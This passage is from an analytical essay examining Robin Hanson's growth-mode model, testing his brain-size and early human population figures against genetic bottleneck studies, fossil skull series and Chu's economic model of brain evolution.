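Hanson's calculation applies the power at the opposite end of the range. For a 100-tonne animal with a human's relative brain size, following the curve from a human body to a whale's lowers the calculated brain weight from nearly 190 kilograms to about 34 kilograms. That is still four times the weight of the heaviest real brain, but much of the earlier discrepancy came from the formula rather than from combining records from different species.

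The effect on the doubling time is smaller. If brain size rises with the 0.4 power of body size in giant animals, Hanson's inputs give a doubling time of 39 million years instead of 34 million. A lower power also makes relative brain size rise more steeply between worm-sized and human-sized animals, which shortens the doubling time. The two changes partly cancel, but we can't tell which is larger without redoing Russell's list.

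### Averages over pauses and spurts

An average growth rate can be calculated from any two points, even if growth between them was not steady. The maximum size of organisms grew 10^16-fold over 3.5 billion years, which is 53 doublings, or an average of one every 66 million years. That is very close to Hanson's doubling time of 70 million years for the largest animal. But maximum size hardly changed for about a billion of those years. Steady growth at the average rate would have multiplied it more than 30,000-fold in that time.

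Logarithmic scales make such pauses easy to overlook. Suppose brain size follows Hanson's trend and then stops growing for 100 million years. It would then be about an eighth of what the trend predicts, but on a graph covering all 16 doublings, the gap would be less than a fifth of the height. A straight line could still seem to fit if there were only a few early points, each uncertain by a factor of two or three. Russell's first list had only five entries covering more than 600 million years.

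Fossils from the end of the age of dinosaurs allow a rough check on actual brain size. If the largest brain had doubled every 34 million years to reach the size of the sperm whale's, it would have weighed about two kilograms 66 million years ago. *Tyrannosaurus* had one of the larger dinosaur brains, and its brain cavity held less than half a litre. If 400 grams was close to the maximum at the time, the largest brain has doubled about every 15 million years since then, compared with about every 41 million years before, starting from the 0.12 grams that Hanson's trend implies for 550 million years ago. An undiscovered animal with a bigger brain would narrow the difference, but known fossils suggest that growth sped up once mammals replaced the dinosaurs.

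In Hanson's defence, a growth mode describes only an average rate, and growth was uneven in the human modes too. The waves around his curve for world product last between 0.5 and about 1.7 times the farming mode's doubling time. Waves of the same relative length in the brain mode would last about 20 to 55 million years, so the ten million years in which mammal bodies outgrew their brains would not be unusual. The changes in brain growth rate are also small compared with the step into the hunting mode. Brain size may have grown almost three times as fast after the dinosaurs as before, whereas growth in the hunting mode was about 150 times as fast as in the brain mode. So Hanson can still say that brains grew far more slowly than early human populations.

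The defence works less well for the burst of growth in body size between 600 and 450 million years ago. The burst lasted about 20 doublings, at twelve times the rate of the period that followed. The extra term in Hanson's plain sum is only 15 times as fast as farming and dominates for just three of its own doublings. By that standard, the burst could count as a separate growth mode, but it would fit poorly in his sequence because the growth after it was slower.

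## Early human populations as a growth mode

The hunting mode's growth rate is based on only three population figures from Hanson: 10,000 people in two million BC, half a million in 750,000 BC and four million in 10,000 BC.

### Two intervals with nearly the same growth rate

The human population grew from 10,000 to half a million over 1.25 million years. That is a factor of 50, or 5.64 doublings, at one doubling every 221,000 years. It then grew from half a million to four million in 740,000 years, which is three doublings at one every 247,000 years. The two doubling times differ by about 11%, as one would expect if the population grew exponentially throughout.

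The agreement depends on how Hanson dated one population estimate. His source gives a population of half a million for the whole period between one million and 500,000 BC, and he placed that estimate in the middle. If it belongs at one million BC, the population doubled every 177,000 years before that date and every 330,000 years after it, so growth slowed by almost half. If it belongs at 500,000 BC, the population doubled every 266,000 years before that date and every 163,000 years after it, so growth sped up by about 60%.

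The average doubling time over the whole era is more reliable, because even large errors in the starting or ending population change it only modestly. If the starting population was 40,000 instead of 10,000, the average rises from 230,000 to 300,000 years, and if it was 2,500, the average falls to 187,000. But the endpoints can't show whether growth was steady between them, and a single intermediate point provides only one check. A population that crashed and recovered several times could give the same three numbers.

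In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson writes that the population must have doubled about every quarter of a million years if growth in this era was fairly steady, "as we believe". He does not claim to have shown that growth was steady.

### Where the numbers come from

Hanson took his two oldest figures from a review published in 2000 by the anthropologist John Hawks and three colleagues. He writes that a wide range of genetic evidence suggested to them a population of about 10,000 at two million BC. A passage of the review quoted in BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present* shows that the 10,000 was an input to their calculation. They supposed that our lineage began about two million years ago with a bottleneck, a period when a population is very small, and then expanded quickly to 10,000. For the start of farming, they used an existing estimate of six million.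 They then joined the two figures with a compound growth equation,

N(t) = N₀ × (1 + i)^t,

where N₀ is the starting population, i is the growth rate per year and t is the number of years. These inputs give a growth rate of 0.00032% a year, or a doubling time of about 216,000 years.

Hawks and his colleagues based their case for a small start largely on fossils. Early members of our lineage had much larger brains and bodies than the australopithecines, the hominids that preceded them. The researchers took this abrupt change as a sign that the lineage had descended from a small, isolated group. According to University of Michigan's *Study puts 'Eve theory' of human evolution to rest*, they then found that genetic data could not rule out exponential growth from that point on. This is weaker than evidence for exponential growth, since the same data might also be consistent with many other histories.

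The half million comes from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. In *On the Number of Members of the Genus Homo*, Weiss (1984) set out to correct the popular claim that more people are alive now than had ever lived before, which he traced to a misuse of exponential growth models. He estimated early populations by multiplying a density typical of recent hunter-gatherers by the area that people seem to have occupied, judging from archaeological sites. Because the density is fixed, the estimated population can grow only as fast as its territory, so it would not include any growth from better tools that let more people live on the same land.

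The figures that Hanson discarded came from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who in 1960 had also multiplied assumed densities by occupied areas. Deevey put the population at 125,000 in one million BC, one million in 300,000 BC and 3.3 million in 25,000 BC. With the same four million in 10,000 BC as the endpoint, his figures give an average doubling time of 198,000 years, so replacing them changed the hunting mode's growth rate very little. The shape of growth does differ, because Deevey's doubling time falls from 233,000 years in the first interval to 158,000 in the next, which looks more like hyperbolic growth than a steady mode. Neither series can settle which shape is right, because both depend on assumed densities, and Weiss assumed that his was constant.

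### Effective population size

Geneticists estimate past population sizes from the differences between living people's DNA. Their estimates are of effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would show the same genetic variation. It is usually well below the number of people alive, because children and old people do not breed and some adults have many more surviving children than others. A common rule of thumb is that the head count is about three times the effective size.

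Fluctuations in population size widen the gap between effective and actual size. The long-run effective size of a fluctuating population is close to the harmonic mean of its sizes in each generation, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/N over all generations. This mean stays close to the smallest values. A population with 1,000 breeding members in one generation and 100,000 in the next has an ordinary average of 50,500 but a harmonic mean of only 1,980.

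A large and growing population could have a small effective size, because long-run effective size depends on the harmonic mean of the population over time, which is weighted towards the smallest values. The growth curve from 10,000 to six million people has a harmonic mean of about 64,000. If a third of people bred, the effective size would be about 21,000, close to many genetic estimates. However, a population that stayed at 64,000 for two million years would have the same harmonic mean, so the match does not favour growth over a constant population.

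Others have read similar genetic figures as evidence against growth. *The few and the many*, a blog post, quotes a news report on a 2010 estimate of 18,500 breeding individuals, or about 55,500 people in all. The reporter inferred that the population had been small and "fairly constant" for most of the last million years. Hanson's curve, by contrast, rises from about 200,000 people at the start of that period to four million near its end.

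The geneticist Lynn Jorde told Scientific American that he expects effective and actual population sizes to have differed much less among early humans than they do today. The difference could still have been large if local groups often died out and their neighbours resettled the land. Everyone alive would then descend from the few groups that survived, however many people had lived at any one time.

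Several genetic studies find that the population shrank during the first half of Hanson's hunting era. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* bases this on the age of the most recent common ancestor of all present-day copies of a gene. That ancestor lived more than two million years ago at 19% of the places in the genome that the paper considers. If the effective population size had always been 10,000, the share would be about 2%, and if it had always been 100,000, the share would be almost 100%. A sudden drop from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago would produce the observed 19%.

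*Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reaches a similar result with PSMC, which compares the two copies of each stretch of DNA that a person inherits. In a small population, two copies tend to share a recent ancestor, so the ages of shared ancestors along the genome indicate how population size changed. In all four groups studied (Khoisan, Yoruba, European and Asian), effective size declined between two million and 500,000 years ago and recovered by 200,000 years ago. Some newer work assumes half the mutation rate used here and a slightly longer generation, which would make each date more than twice as old. The decline would then have started long before the hunting mode and ended a little over a million years ago.

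### The disputed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported a much deeper fall in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. From the genomes of 3,154 living people, they calculated that our ancestors numbered about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Scientific American's *Human Ancestors Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago* quotes Haipeng Li, who co-led the work, as saying that about 98.7% of human ancestors were lost. That implies a breeding population of about 98,000 before the crash.

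If there were three people for every breeder, the ancestral population during the bottleneck was about 3,800, while Hanson's curve gives about 300,000 at that time. To reach half a million by 750,000 BC, the survivors would have had to double every 8,700 years, about 26 times as fast as in the hunting mode. The bottleneck also lasted half the hunting mode's doubling time. Hanson's curve could still describe average growth over two million years, but growth was not steady, since the population fell to about an eightieth of the trend.

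Hu and colleagues used a new method called FitCoal, which works from the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many genetic variants appear once in the sample, how many appear twice, and so on. The tally reduces a huge amount of DNA to a short list of numbers, and very different population histories can produce almost the same list.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, tested whether FitCoal would find a bottleneck that was not there. They calculated the spectrum that the proposed crash should leave, then used another program, mushi, to find a smoother history, with only a mild decline, that would leave a very similar spectrum. Two established methods, Relate and MSMC2, both recovered roughly the right history from DNA simulated under this smoother history. FitCoal inferred a sharp, severe crash, even though they gave it the smoother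 history's exact expected spectrum, free of sampling noise.

They also found it odd that FitCoal detected the crash in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so all of these populations should carry traces of anything that happened to their shared ancestors 900,000 years ago. *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that the model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. Other established methods have also failed to find the crash, according to IFLScience.

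The bottleneck's proponents replied in July 2026. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), they ran ten billion simulations to establish the correct spectrum for comparison. FitCoal matched it in 194 of 215 categories and was off by at most one generation in the rest, while mushi's errors were about a hundred times larger. Only FitCoal detected the bottleneck in a simulated population that had gone through it. They also reported no significant difference between the bottlenecks inferred for African and non-African populations, which answers the objection about Africa.

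The comparison with mushi answers less of the criticism. It shows that mushi can miss a real bottleneck, but Deng and colleagues had shown that FitCoal can infer one where none occurred. Inaccurate spectra from mushi might have affected the smooth history that Deng and colleagues built, but a simulation that contains a bottleneck cannot test whether FitCoal infers false ones. Greater accuracy also does not explain why a history without the crash fits the data better in Cousins and Durvasula's test. On the present evidence, a mild decline is more likely than a near-extinction.

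Fossils and stone tools are hard to reconcile with a population crash across all early humans. The new study's team cites a gap in the African fossil record and a colder climate as evidence for the crash. Chris Stringer, a palaeoanthropologist at London's Natural History Museum, accepts that cold periods grew longer and more intense about 900,000 years ago. But he says in the museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that if the effects were severe worldwide, it is surprising not to find more of a gap everywhere. He and Nick Ashton, as quoted in Popular Archaeology, conclude that any crash had limited or short-lived effects on human lineages other than our own.

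### Two populations that merged

Most of these genetic methods assume that the ancestors of living people formed a single, randomly mating population. If they did not, a change in how groups were connected can look like a change in their numbers. Two copies of a gene in separate groups cannot share an ancestor who lived while the groups were separated, so their common ancestor is older than it would be in a single population of the same size. PSMC estimates a larger population when the common ancestor is older. For any history of changing size in a single population, some divided population of constant size gives exactly the same pattern of ancestor ages.

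*A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) presents a way to separate some of these cases. Neighbouring stretches of DNA often have ancestors of different ages, and how the age changes from one stretch to the next differs between divided and undivided populations. The paper's program, cobraa, uses those changes to look for a population that split in two and later merged. In a simulation where both halves kept a constant size, PSMC inferred a rise and fall in population size that never happened, while cobraa came much closer to the truth.

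Cousins and colleagues applied cobraa to one genome from each of 26 present-day populations. In the best-fitting history, two groups separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, with one contributing around 80% of modern people's ancestry and the other around 20%. The larger contributor went through a sharp bottleneck immediately after the split and then grew until the merger. The researchers found no model without this bottleneck that fit comparably well. The larger contributor also seems to have been the main source of Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct relatives of modern humans.

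The larger contributor's long recovery resembles the growth that Hanson assumed, but it followed a collapse and began about half a million years after his starting date. The smaller contributor's effective size was held constant at about 39,200 because the program could not reliably estimate changes in it, so adding the two groups together gives no independent measure of total growth. Cousins and colleagues also discuss a rival model in which two ancestral groups separated about 1.7 million years ago, continued to interbreed, and stayed constant in size, with no early bottleneck. The genetic evidence for a divided ancestry is therefore fairly good, but it provides poor support for any particular curve of total population size.

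### Which hominids the series counts

Hanson's three population figures cover different groups. The 10,000 in two million BC are the founders of one new lineage and exclude the other hominids then living in Africa. The half million in 750,000 BC are all the humans in the Old World, including *Homo erectus* in Asia. The four million in 10,000 BC are *Homo sapiens*, by then the only or almost the only human species left.

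Hawks and his colleagues considered the series consistent because they regarded humans throughout the Old World as one evolving species from two million years ago onwards. The University of Michigan quotes Hawks as saying that their findings put to rest the "Eve theory", in which modern humans arose recently in Africa and replaced all the others. DNA from Neanderthals later showed that modern humans interbred with them, but the Neanderthal share of present-day ancestry is small. Most of the people in Weiss's half million probably left few or no living descendants.

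In a passage quoted in *The Singularity and economic history* (2011), Hanson describes the growth as that of the "human niche", the number of human-like creatures that the world could support. He adds that our own ancestors may have grown faster than the niche, because "groups might kill off other groups to take over the niche". If the niche held 300,000 people 870,000 years ago and only 4,000 of them were our ancestors, their descendants could have grown 75-fold by displacing everyone else, without the niche growing at all. A severe bottleneck in our own line would then be compatible with smooth growth in the total population.

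However, a count of the whole niche needs a different starting figure. Weiss estimates that about 44 billion members of the genus *Homo* lived between its origin, which he put at 4.5 million years ago, and the appearance of *Homo erectus*. Because that date is so early, his total must include creatures now usually classed as australopithecines. If they lived for 20 to 25 years on average, roughly 300,000 to 450,000 were alive at a time. If the niche already held 300,000 in two million BC, its population grew only 13-fold by 10,000 BC, doubling every 530,000 years. One could exclude australopithecines from the niche on the grounds that they did not live as humans did, but then the early growth from 10,000 to half a million comes partly from one hominid replacing others and partly from its spread into new regions.

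The table shows how much the doubling time depends on the choice of figures. The last row assumes that the disputed bottleneck was real and that there were three people for every breeder.

| Population counted | Start | End | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's series | 10,000 in 2 million BC | 4 million in 10,000 BC | 230,000 years |
| Curve from the 2000 review | 10,000 about 2 million years ago | 6 million about 10,000 years ago | 216,000 years |
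| Deevey's older series | 125,000 in 1 million BC | 4 million in 10,000 BC | 198,000 years |
| All hominids, using Weiss's total | 300,000 in 2 million BC | 4 million in 10,000 BC | 530,000 years |
| Our ancestors only, after the bottleneck | 3,800 in 811,000 BC | 4 million in 10,000 BC | 80,000 years |

### How fast foragers can grow

Both recent and prehistoric forager populations could grow far faster than any of these averages. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, estimated population changes from the number of dated archaeological samples from each period. They found that forager populations in what are now Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year over several thousand years after the last ice age, doubling every 1,700 years or so. European societies that were taking up farming grew at the same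 rate. These counts measure population indirectly, and researchers must correct them because older remains are less likely to survive, but the estimated growth rate would have to be more than a hundred times too high to match the hunting mode's average.

Growth this fast cannot have continued for long stretches of the hunting era. At 0.04% a year, a single couple would have four million descendants after about 36,000 years. Either most forager populations barely grew most of the time, or repeated collapses cancelled their growth.

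If a population doubles every 1,733 years, but a drought or epidemic kills half of it after each doubling, it never grows in the long run. If each disaster kills 49.7% instead, the population doubles about every 200,000 years, close to the hunting mode's average. If each kills 49%, it doubles about every 61,000 years. Rarer disasters must kill a larger share to cancel growth. After 10,000 years without a disaster, the population would be 55 times larger, and a disaster would have to kill 98% of it to undo the gain.

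In this example, the average rate of one doubling every 200,000 years is the small difference between fast growth and large losses, and the population never grows steadily at that pace. A slight change in the death toll can triple that average rate, so a slightly milder climate could produce faster average growth without any new way of living. The hunting mode would then be quite unlike the industrial one, in which the economy grows at close to its average rate in most decades.

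Hanson's idea of a niche offers a different explanation for the same fluctuations. If land and technology limit the size of a population, it grows fast when it is below that limit. A group that loses 90% of its members and then doubles every 1,733 years recovers in less than 6,000 years, a small fraction of the hunting mode's doubling time. Better tools and wider territory could raise the limit slowly and steadily, and the population would follow it over long periods. Confirming this would require evidence that successive population peaks lie along a steadily rising line, which three estimates spread over two million years cannot provide.

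Zahid, Robinson and Kelly also found that forager populations grew as fast as those of early farmers. They explain this by proposing that climate or human biology controlled long-term growth, regardless of how people got their food. Hanson's farming mode grew about 250 times as fast as his hunting mode, but only about twice as fast as these foragers. Part of the speed-up that Hanson attributes to farming may therefore have come from the end of the ice age.

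### Hanson's test against archaeology

Hanson has proposed testing his account of the hunting era against the past. On Overcoming Bias, he notes that many researchers saw a revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago, comparable in importance to farming or industry. His model predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until it neared the full speed of farming about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. The model does not allow for another growth mode starting around 50,000 years ago.

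He quotes a report from an archaeological meeting as support. The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had argued in 2000 that modern behaviour, including creativity, had roots in Africa going back some 300,000 years. At the meeting, researchers presented evidence that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than previously thought. Others described a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with many objects typical of much later sites, which suggested that farming villages also developed gradually.

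Clear evidence that population growth jumped a hundredfold 50,000 years ago and stayed high would have counted against Hanson by adding a mode that his sequence lacks. But the findings he cites are about tools and settlements. He holds that most great inventions, even writing, left growth rates unchanged, so he could have treated a burst of art and toolmaking as another such invention. A theory of continuous acceleration would also predict gradual change, and some of these changes began long before Hanson's 100,000 years.

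The prediction does not follow from his CES fit either, in which farming takes over within about 2,400 years. If the transition to farming were as gradual as the transition to industry, relative to each mode's doubling time, it would take about 62,000 years. The blog post assumes roughly this smoother transition.

Population estimates provide a harder test of the smoother version. Hanson estimates that in 1750, halfway between 1600 and 1900, the world economy doubled about once a century, roughly a seventh of its later rate of one doubling every 15 years. A seventh of farming's growth rate is one doubling every 6,000 years. If the human population was growing that fast 50,000 years ago, around the time people reached Australia, and never slowed down, it grew at least 77-fold by 10,000 BC. Hanson puts the population at that date at four million, so no more than about 52,000 people could have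 been alive 50,000 years ago. His own hunting curve gives more than three million for that time.

Hanson could answer that his prediction concerns growth in capacity, and that rare disasters may have temporarily kept people from using that capacity. But then capacity would have had to grow faster than population for tens of thousands of years, and population is his series' only measure of capacity for the hunting era.

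## Joining brain size to population

Hanson's extended series has no population figures for the time before two million years ago. Its first mode measures the size of the largest animal brain, and from the start of the hunting era the series measures the number of people instead. Hanson estimates that the largest brain doubled in size every 34 million years and the hunting population doubled every 230,000 years, which gives a speed-up factor of 148. The CES fit puts the hunting population's doubling time at 224,000 years, which gives a factor of 152. In each fit, this factor falls between the two later speed-up factors.

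Hanson counts speed-ups in doublings, so an eightfold speed-up counts as three. The steps of the CES fit are then 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings, which makes the brain mode look like part of a regular series, though Hanson is more cautious about it. He warns that brain size is not directly comparable with world product, calls the brain mode a "reference mode", and puts its 16 doublings in quotation marks in the column for doublings of world product.

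The regularity depends partly on a change of data. In March 2000, Hanson was still using Deevey's older population estimates, and his CES fit to them had two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1.37 million and 130,000 years. If he had put the brain mode before those two, the speed-up factors would have been 25, 10.5, 143 and 144, two of them far short of a hundredfold. Within three weeks he had replaced Deevey's figures, merged the two early modes into one and added the brain mode. He had an independent reason to switch, because the newer estimates had just come out, but the brain mode fits the pattern only with those estimates.

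### What a doubling is worth

Dividing one doubling time by another gives a meaningful speed-up only if the two doublings are equivalent. A brain that doubles in volume every 34 million years doubles in length only every 102 million, because volume is proportional to the cube of length. If Hanson had measured the same brains by length, the speed-up factor would have been 443 instead of 148.

Suppose the quantity that matters is an underlying capacity proportional to brain size to the power k. Capacity then doubles every 34/k million years, and the speed-up factor is 148/k. Hanson implicitly sets k at 1. If doubling brain size quadrupled capacity, k would be 2 and the factor would be 74. The claim that every mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before holds only if k is below about 1.5, and Hanson does not estimate k.

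This problem largely doesn't affect the later transitions. Hunters, farmers and factory workers are all people, and world product measures the monetary value of what they produce. The estimates have large errors, but a doubling refers to the same quantity in 5000 BC as in 1950.

### Hanson's reason for joining them

Hanson joined the two quantities because an economy could not begin until some animal had hands and a human-sized brain. This may explain why the hunting mode began when it did, but it does not put brain growth and population growth on the same scale. Large animals also could not evolve until there was enough oxygen, but that does not make the doubling of atmospheric oxygen an early mode of economic growth.

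In Hanson's account of the later transitions, a single quantity, the size of the economy, grew faster after it reached a certain level. The earlier transition involves two quantities, because the human population began to grow after brains reached a certain size.

An economy required a large brain in an animal with hands. If Hanson's trend ends with the sperm whale's brain of nearly 8 kilograms, the largest brain passed the human level of 1.4 kilograms about 84 million years ago. The true date was probably later, but whales, parrots and crows still evolved large brains for their size about 20 million years before humans did, according to *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*. None of them founded an economy. The growth rate relevant to Hanson's reason is therefore that of brain size in primates, especially hominids.

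### The growth of hominid brains

Skulls extend the record of brain size into the period after hominids appear. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls from the last 3.2 million years. He left out the large-toothed hominids, which were a separate branch, and two late species with small brains. He fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of brain volume against time. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by the slope of that line.

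The slope for all 233 skulls is 0.416 per million years, a doubling every 1.7 million years. Gingerich also analysed the older studies separately. The 99 skulls that Kenneth Beals and his colleagues listed in 1984 give a slope of 0.454, a doubling every 1.5 million years. The 94 skulls in a 2003 study by Sang-Hee Lee and Milford Wolpoff, all from the genus *Homo*, give 0.356, a doubling every 1.9 million years.

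Compared with Hanson's doubling time of 34 million years, these rates imply that brain growth sped up by a factor of 22 for Beals's skulls, 20 for the combined series and 17 for Lee and Wolpoff's. Using the figure for Beals's skulls, Hanson's factor of 148 is therefore the product of a speed-up of about 22 in brain growth and a factor of 6.6 from switching from the size of hominid brains to the number of hominids.

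Brain growth then stopped. Gingerich's series ends with a slight reduction since the last ice age. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* compares the fossil record with a model of brain evolution in which brains shrink by about 20 grams, less than actual brains seem to have shrunk. A sequence measured in brain size would have no farming or industrial mode, because brains did not grow in either era.

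### Whether the growth was gradual

Brain size could have averaged one doubling every 1.5 million years through steady growth or a few sudden jumps. In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018), Du, Zipkin and colleagues fitted six models to skulls between 3.2 million and 500,000 years old. The models included a gradual increase, a random walk, no change, and combinations of these. The sample was 94 fossils from 13 species, according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*. Gradual increase was by far the best fit for hominids as a whole.

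Average brain size can rise even if no species changes. *Through Time and Across Traits* notes that a trend can arise because some lineages outlast others, and cites Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who explained the growth of hominid brains this way. Du and colleagues found that growth within lineages accounts for 88% of the increase if the fossils are divided into few species, and 64% if they are divided into many. The rest came from the appearance of large-brained species and the disappearance of small-brained ones.

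Du and colleagues also calculated how fast brains would have grown under constant natural selection of typical strength. Brain size would have risen by a factor of 1.2 every 300,000 years, doubling every 1.1 million years. Growth within lineages was slower than this in every interval but one. They infer that selection for larger brains came in episodes, with pauses too short to show up in the fossil record.

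Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls and allowed for body size. They also found that brains grew within species, but found no single trend common to all hominids. Each species had its own rate, and later species generally had faster ones, with Neanderthals the fastest. Body weights are a weak point, since 184 of the skulls had none. For these, the researchers drew a weight at random from the range for the species or for similar fossils. They repeated the whole analysis a thousand times with new draws, and the result did not change.

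A single doubling time poorly describes growth that speeds up from species to species. Other work also finds acceleration, but in different patterns. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* reports that hominid brains grew at an increasing pace, relative to the size expected for primates, over several million years. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds a sharper change, with australopithecine brains ordinary in size for primates of their weight and a steep rise beginning with *Homo* about 2.5 million years ago.

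In Gingerich's series, brain size seems to have grown in steps. When he grouped the skulls into 100,000-year intervals, brain size hardly changed until two million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, paused until 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until the end of the ice age. If all the growth happened in the two growth phases, brains doubled about every 650,000 years during them, which would raise the speed-up factor to about 50. But this pattern depends on the length of the intervals. With 50,000-year intervals, the growth phases look no different from a random walk, and with 200,000-year intervals, the pauses look no different from one.

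Brains stayed much the same size between 1.5 million and 700,000 years ago, while the population on Hanson's hunting curve doubled about three and a half times. If both records are right, population growth in the hunting era did not depend on continued brain growth.

In the most recent study, *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) question whether there was any steady pressure towards larger brains. They measured the shape and size of the braincase in fossils and recent humans, and scored six models of evolution with a method that penalises complicated ones. Random change and stability scored best, and gradual selection in one direction had almost no support. This is weak evidence against a growth trend, because they arranged their skulls into only a handful of successive groups, too few to test the more complicated models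 properly, and measured the outside of the skull, which includes features such as the brow. They do not dispute that brains grew. Their result concerns the cause of that growth and does not change the average doubling time.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that palaeoanthropologists have long been too inclined to see human evolution as steady change in a single lineage, and that brain size has reinforced this view because it is one of the few skeletal traits that seem to show such change. The average rate of increase since the first *Homo* is fairly well established, but it is not well established that the rate was constant, as a growth mode requires.

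### Short periods and long ones

Evolution looks faster over short periods than over long ones, because many changes later reverse. Gingerich estimates that hominid brain size typically changed by about 1.5% from one generation to the next. Over three million years, the net change averaged only about 0.001% per generation. If every change had been an increase, brains would have doubled in about 1,100 years.

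Gingerich's estimate of how fast hominid brains evolved from one generation to the next is almost exactly the median rate that biologists have measured in living populations. It does not support the belief that human brains evolved unusually fast, which *Evolving a Field* describes as appealing and widespread. Hominid brains grew quickly over the long run because more of their changes went in the same direction.

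This complicates the factor of 22, which compares a rate over 550 million years with one over 2.5 million. Random change adds up only with the square root of time, so the average rate measured over a period four times as long is half as high. The longer period here is about 220 times as long as the shorter one, so a random walk would seem to go about 15 times faster over the shorter period, even if the process had not changed.

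The calculation applies only if animal brains did not grow steadily in one direction, and Hanson did not think they had. In a mailing-list message of January 1997, he described the rise in the size of the largest animals as a random walk, in which a reversal lasting less than 100 million years did not matter. He saw no more evidence of a tendency to evolve larger brains than of a tendency to evolve larger bodies. He cited the same paper by Russell that later supplied the brain mode. If he was right, much of the apparent speed-up between animals and hominids could come from the different lengths of the two records.

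A random walk is also an odd predecessor to the human growth modes. Populations grow exponentially because more people have more children, and economies do so because output funds further investment. An increase in the largest brain size so far does not similarly cause further increases.

### The speed-up under other measures

Hanson could have carried relative brain size or body mass alone across the join, instead of their product. Relative brain size in the human family doubled about every two million years, according to the figure Russell cited. The economist Angus Chu (2024), in *Human Brain Evolution in a Malthusian Economy*, cites estimates that the average human weighed 61.8 kilograms about 1.8 million years ago and 76 kilograms between 75,000 and 36,000 years ago. That is one doubling every 5.9 million years, though the average has since fallen to 58.2 kilograms. Subtracting two thirds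 of the growth in body mass from the growth in Beals's skulls gives a doubling of relative brain size every 1.8 million years, close to Russell's figure.

The table compares the speed-up factors with and without the change to population.

| Measure | Doubling time before the join | Speed-up if population follows | Doubling time of the same measure in hominids | Speed-up if the measure stays the same |
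|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum brain size | 34 million years | 148 | 1.5 million years | 22 |
| Relative brain size | 50 million years | 217 | 2 million years | 25 |
| Body mass | 70 million years | 304 | 5.9 million years, until the late ice age | 12 |
| Hominid brain size | 1.5 million years | 6.6 | – | – |

Under every measure, the long-run average growth rate for animals is far slower than that of the hunting population. Hominid brains also grew much faster than that average, although the different lengths of the two records may exaggerate the gap. The hundredfold regularity does not hold, because the speed-up factor is only between 12 and 25 when the measure is kept the same. That is well below even the factor of 57 between farming and industry in the plain sum.

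The row for maximum brain size is generous to Hanson, because whales held that record throughout the hunting era and the growth of hominid brains did not raise it. Relative brain size allows a fairer comparison, since humans do hold that record, but the hominid figure still comes from a single branch that happened to grow fast. Venditti, Baker and Barton estimate that the human branch changed 23 times as fast as the mammal background, which compares it with other mammals, not with an earlier era. A similar factor can therefore come from one unusual lineage even if the general pace did not change.

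### Chu's model of brains and population

An economic model that linked brain size to population could supply the missing exchange rate. Chu's comes closest. Chu imagines families of hunter-gatherers who share a fixed area of land and differ in brain size, b. A larger brain makes a family better at getting food, but each member also needs more food to survive. The number of children per adult is

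n = (γ/ρ) × (y − s(b)),

where y is food per adult, s(b) is the food an adult needs to survive, ρ is the cost of a child and γ is how much parents value children relative to their own consumption. Food per adult is

y = A(b) × l^α × (Z/N)^(1−α).

Here A(b) is the family's skill at getting food, l is the work each adult does, Z is the land, N is the total population and α is the weight of labour relative to land. As the population grows, each person has less land, so food per adult falls. Families whose brains bring in more extra food than those brains consume have more children, so their share of the population rises.

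Population stops growing when each adult has exactly one child on average. If everyone has brain size b, this happens at

N* = Z × [γ × A(b) × l^α / (ρ + γ × s(b))]^(1/(1−α)).

This equation relates brain size to the number of people. A larger brain can raise or lower the population, depending on whether it increases skill or appetite more.

To find the best brain size, Chu lets skill rise in proportion to brain size, A(b) = 1 + qb, and food needs rise with its square, s(b) = κb². The brain size that wins in the long run is then

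b* = −1/q + √(1/q² + R), where R = ρ/(γκ).

The number q measures how much a larger brain helps, and it rises when people discover tools or fire. Chu measures brain size relative to that of *Homo habilis*, about 620 cubic centimetres, so *Homo sapiens* has a brain size of 2.26. With R at 10, q must rise roughly fourfold, from 0.22 to 0.92, for brains to grow from the *habilis* size to the *sapiens* size.

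The simulated curve resembles the fossil record of the last ten million years, with slow growth at first, an acceleration about 2.5 million years ago and a slowdown towards the present. But the acceleration comes from Chu's assumption that q rises in a straight line until 2.5 million years ago and then about 15 times as steeply. The model shows that better tools could have caused brains to grow. It does not explain why tools improved when they did, and bigger brains in the model do not lead to the invention of better tools.

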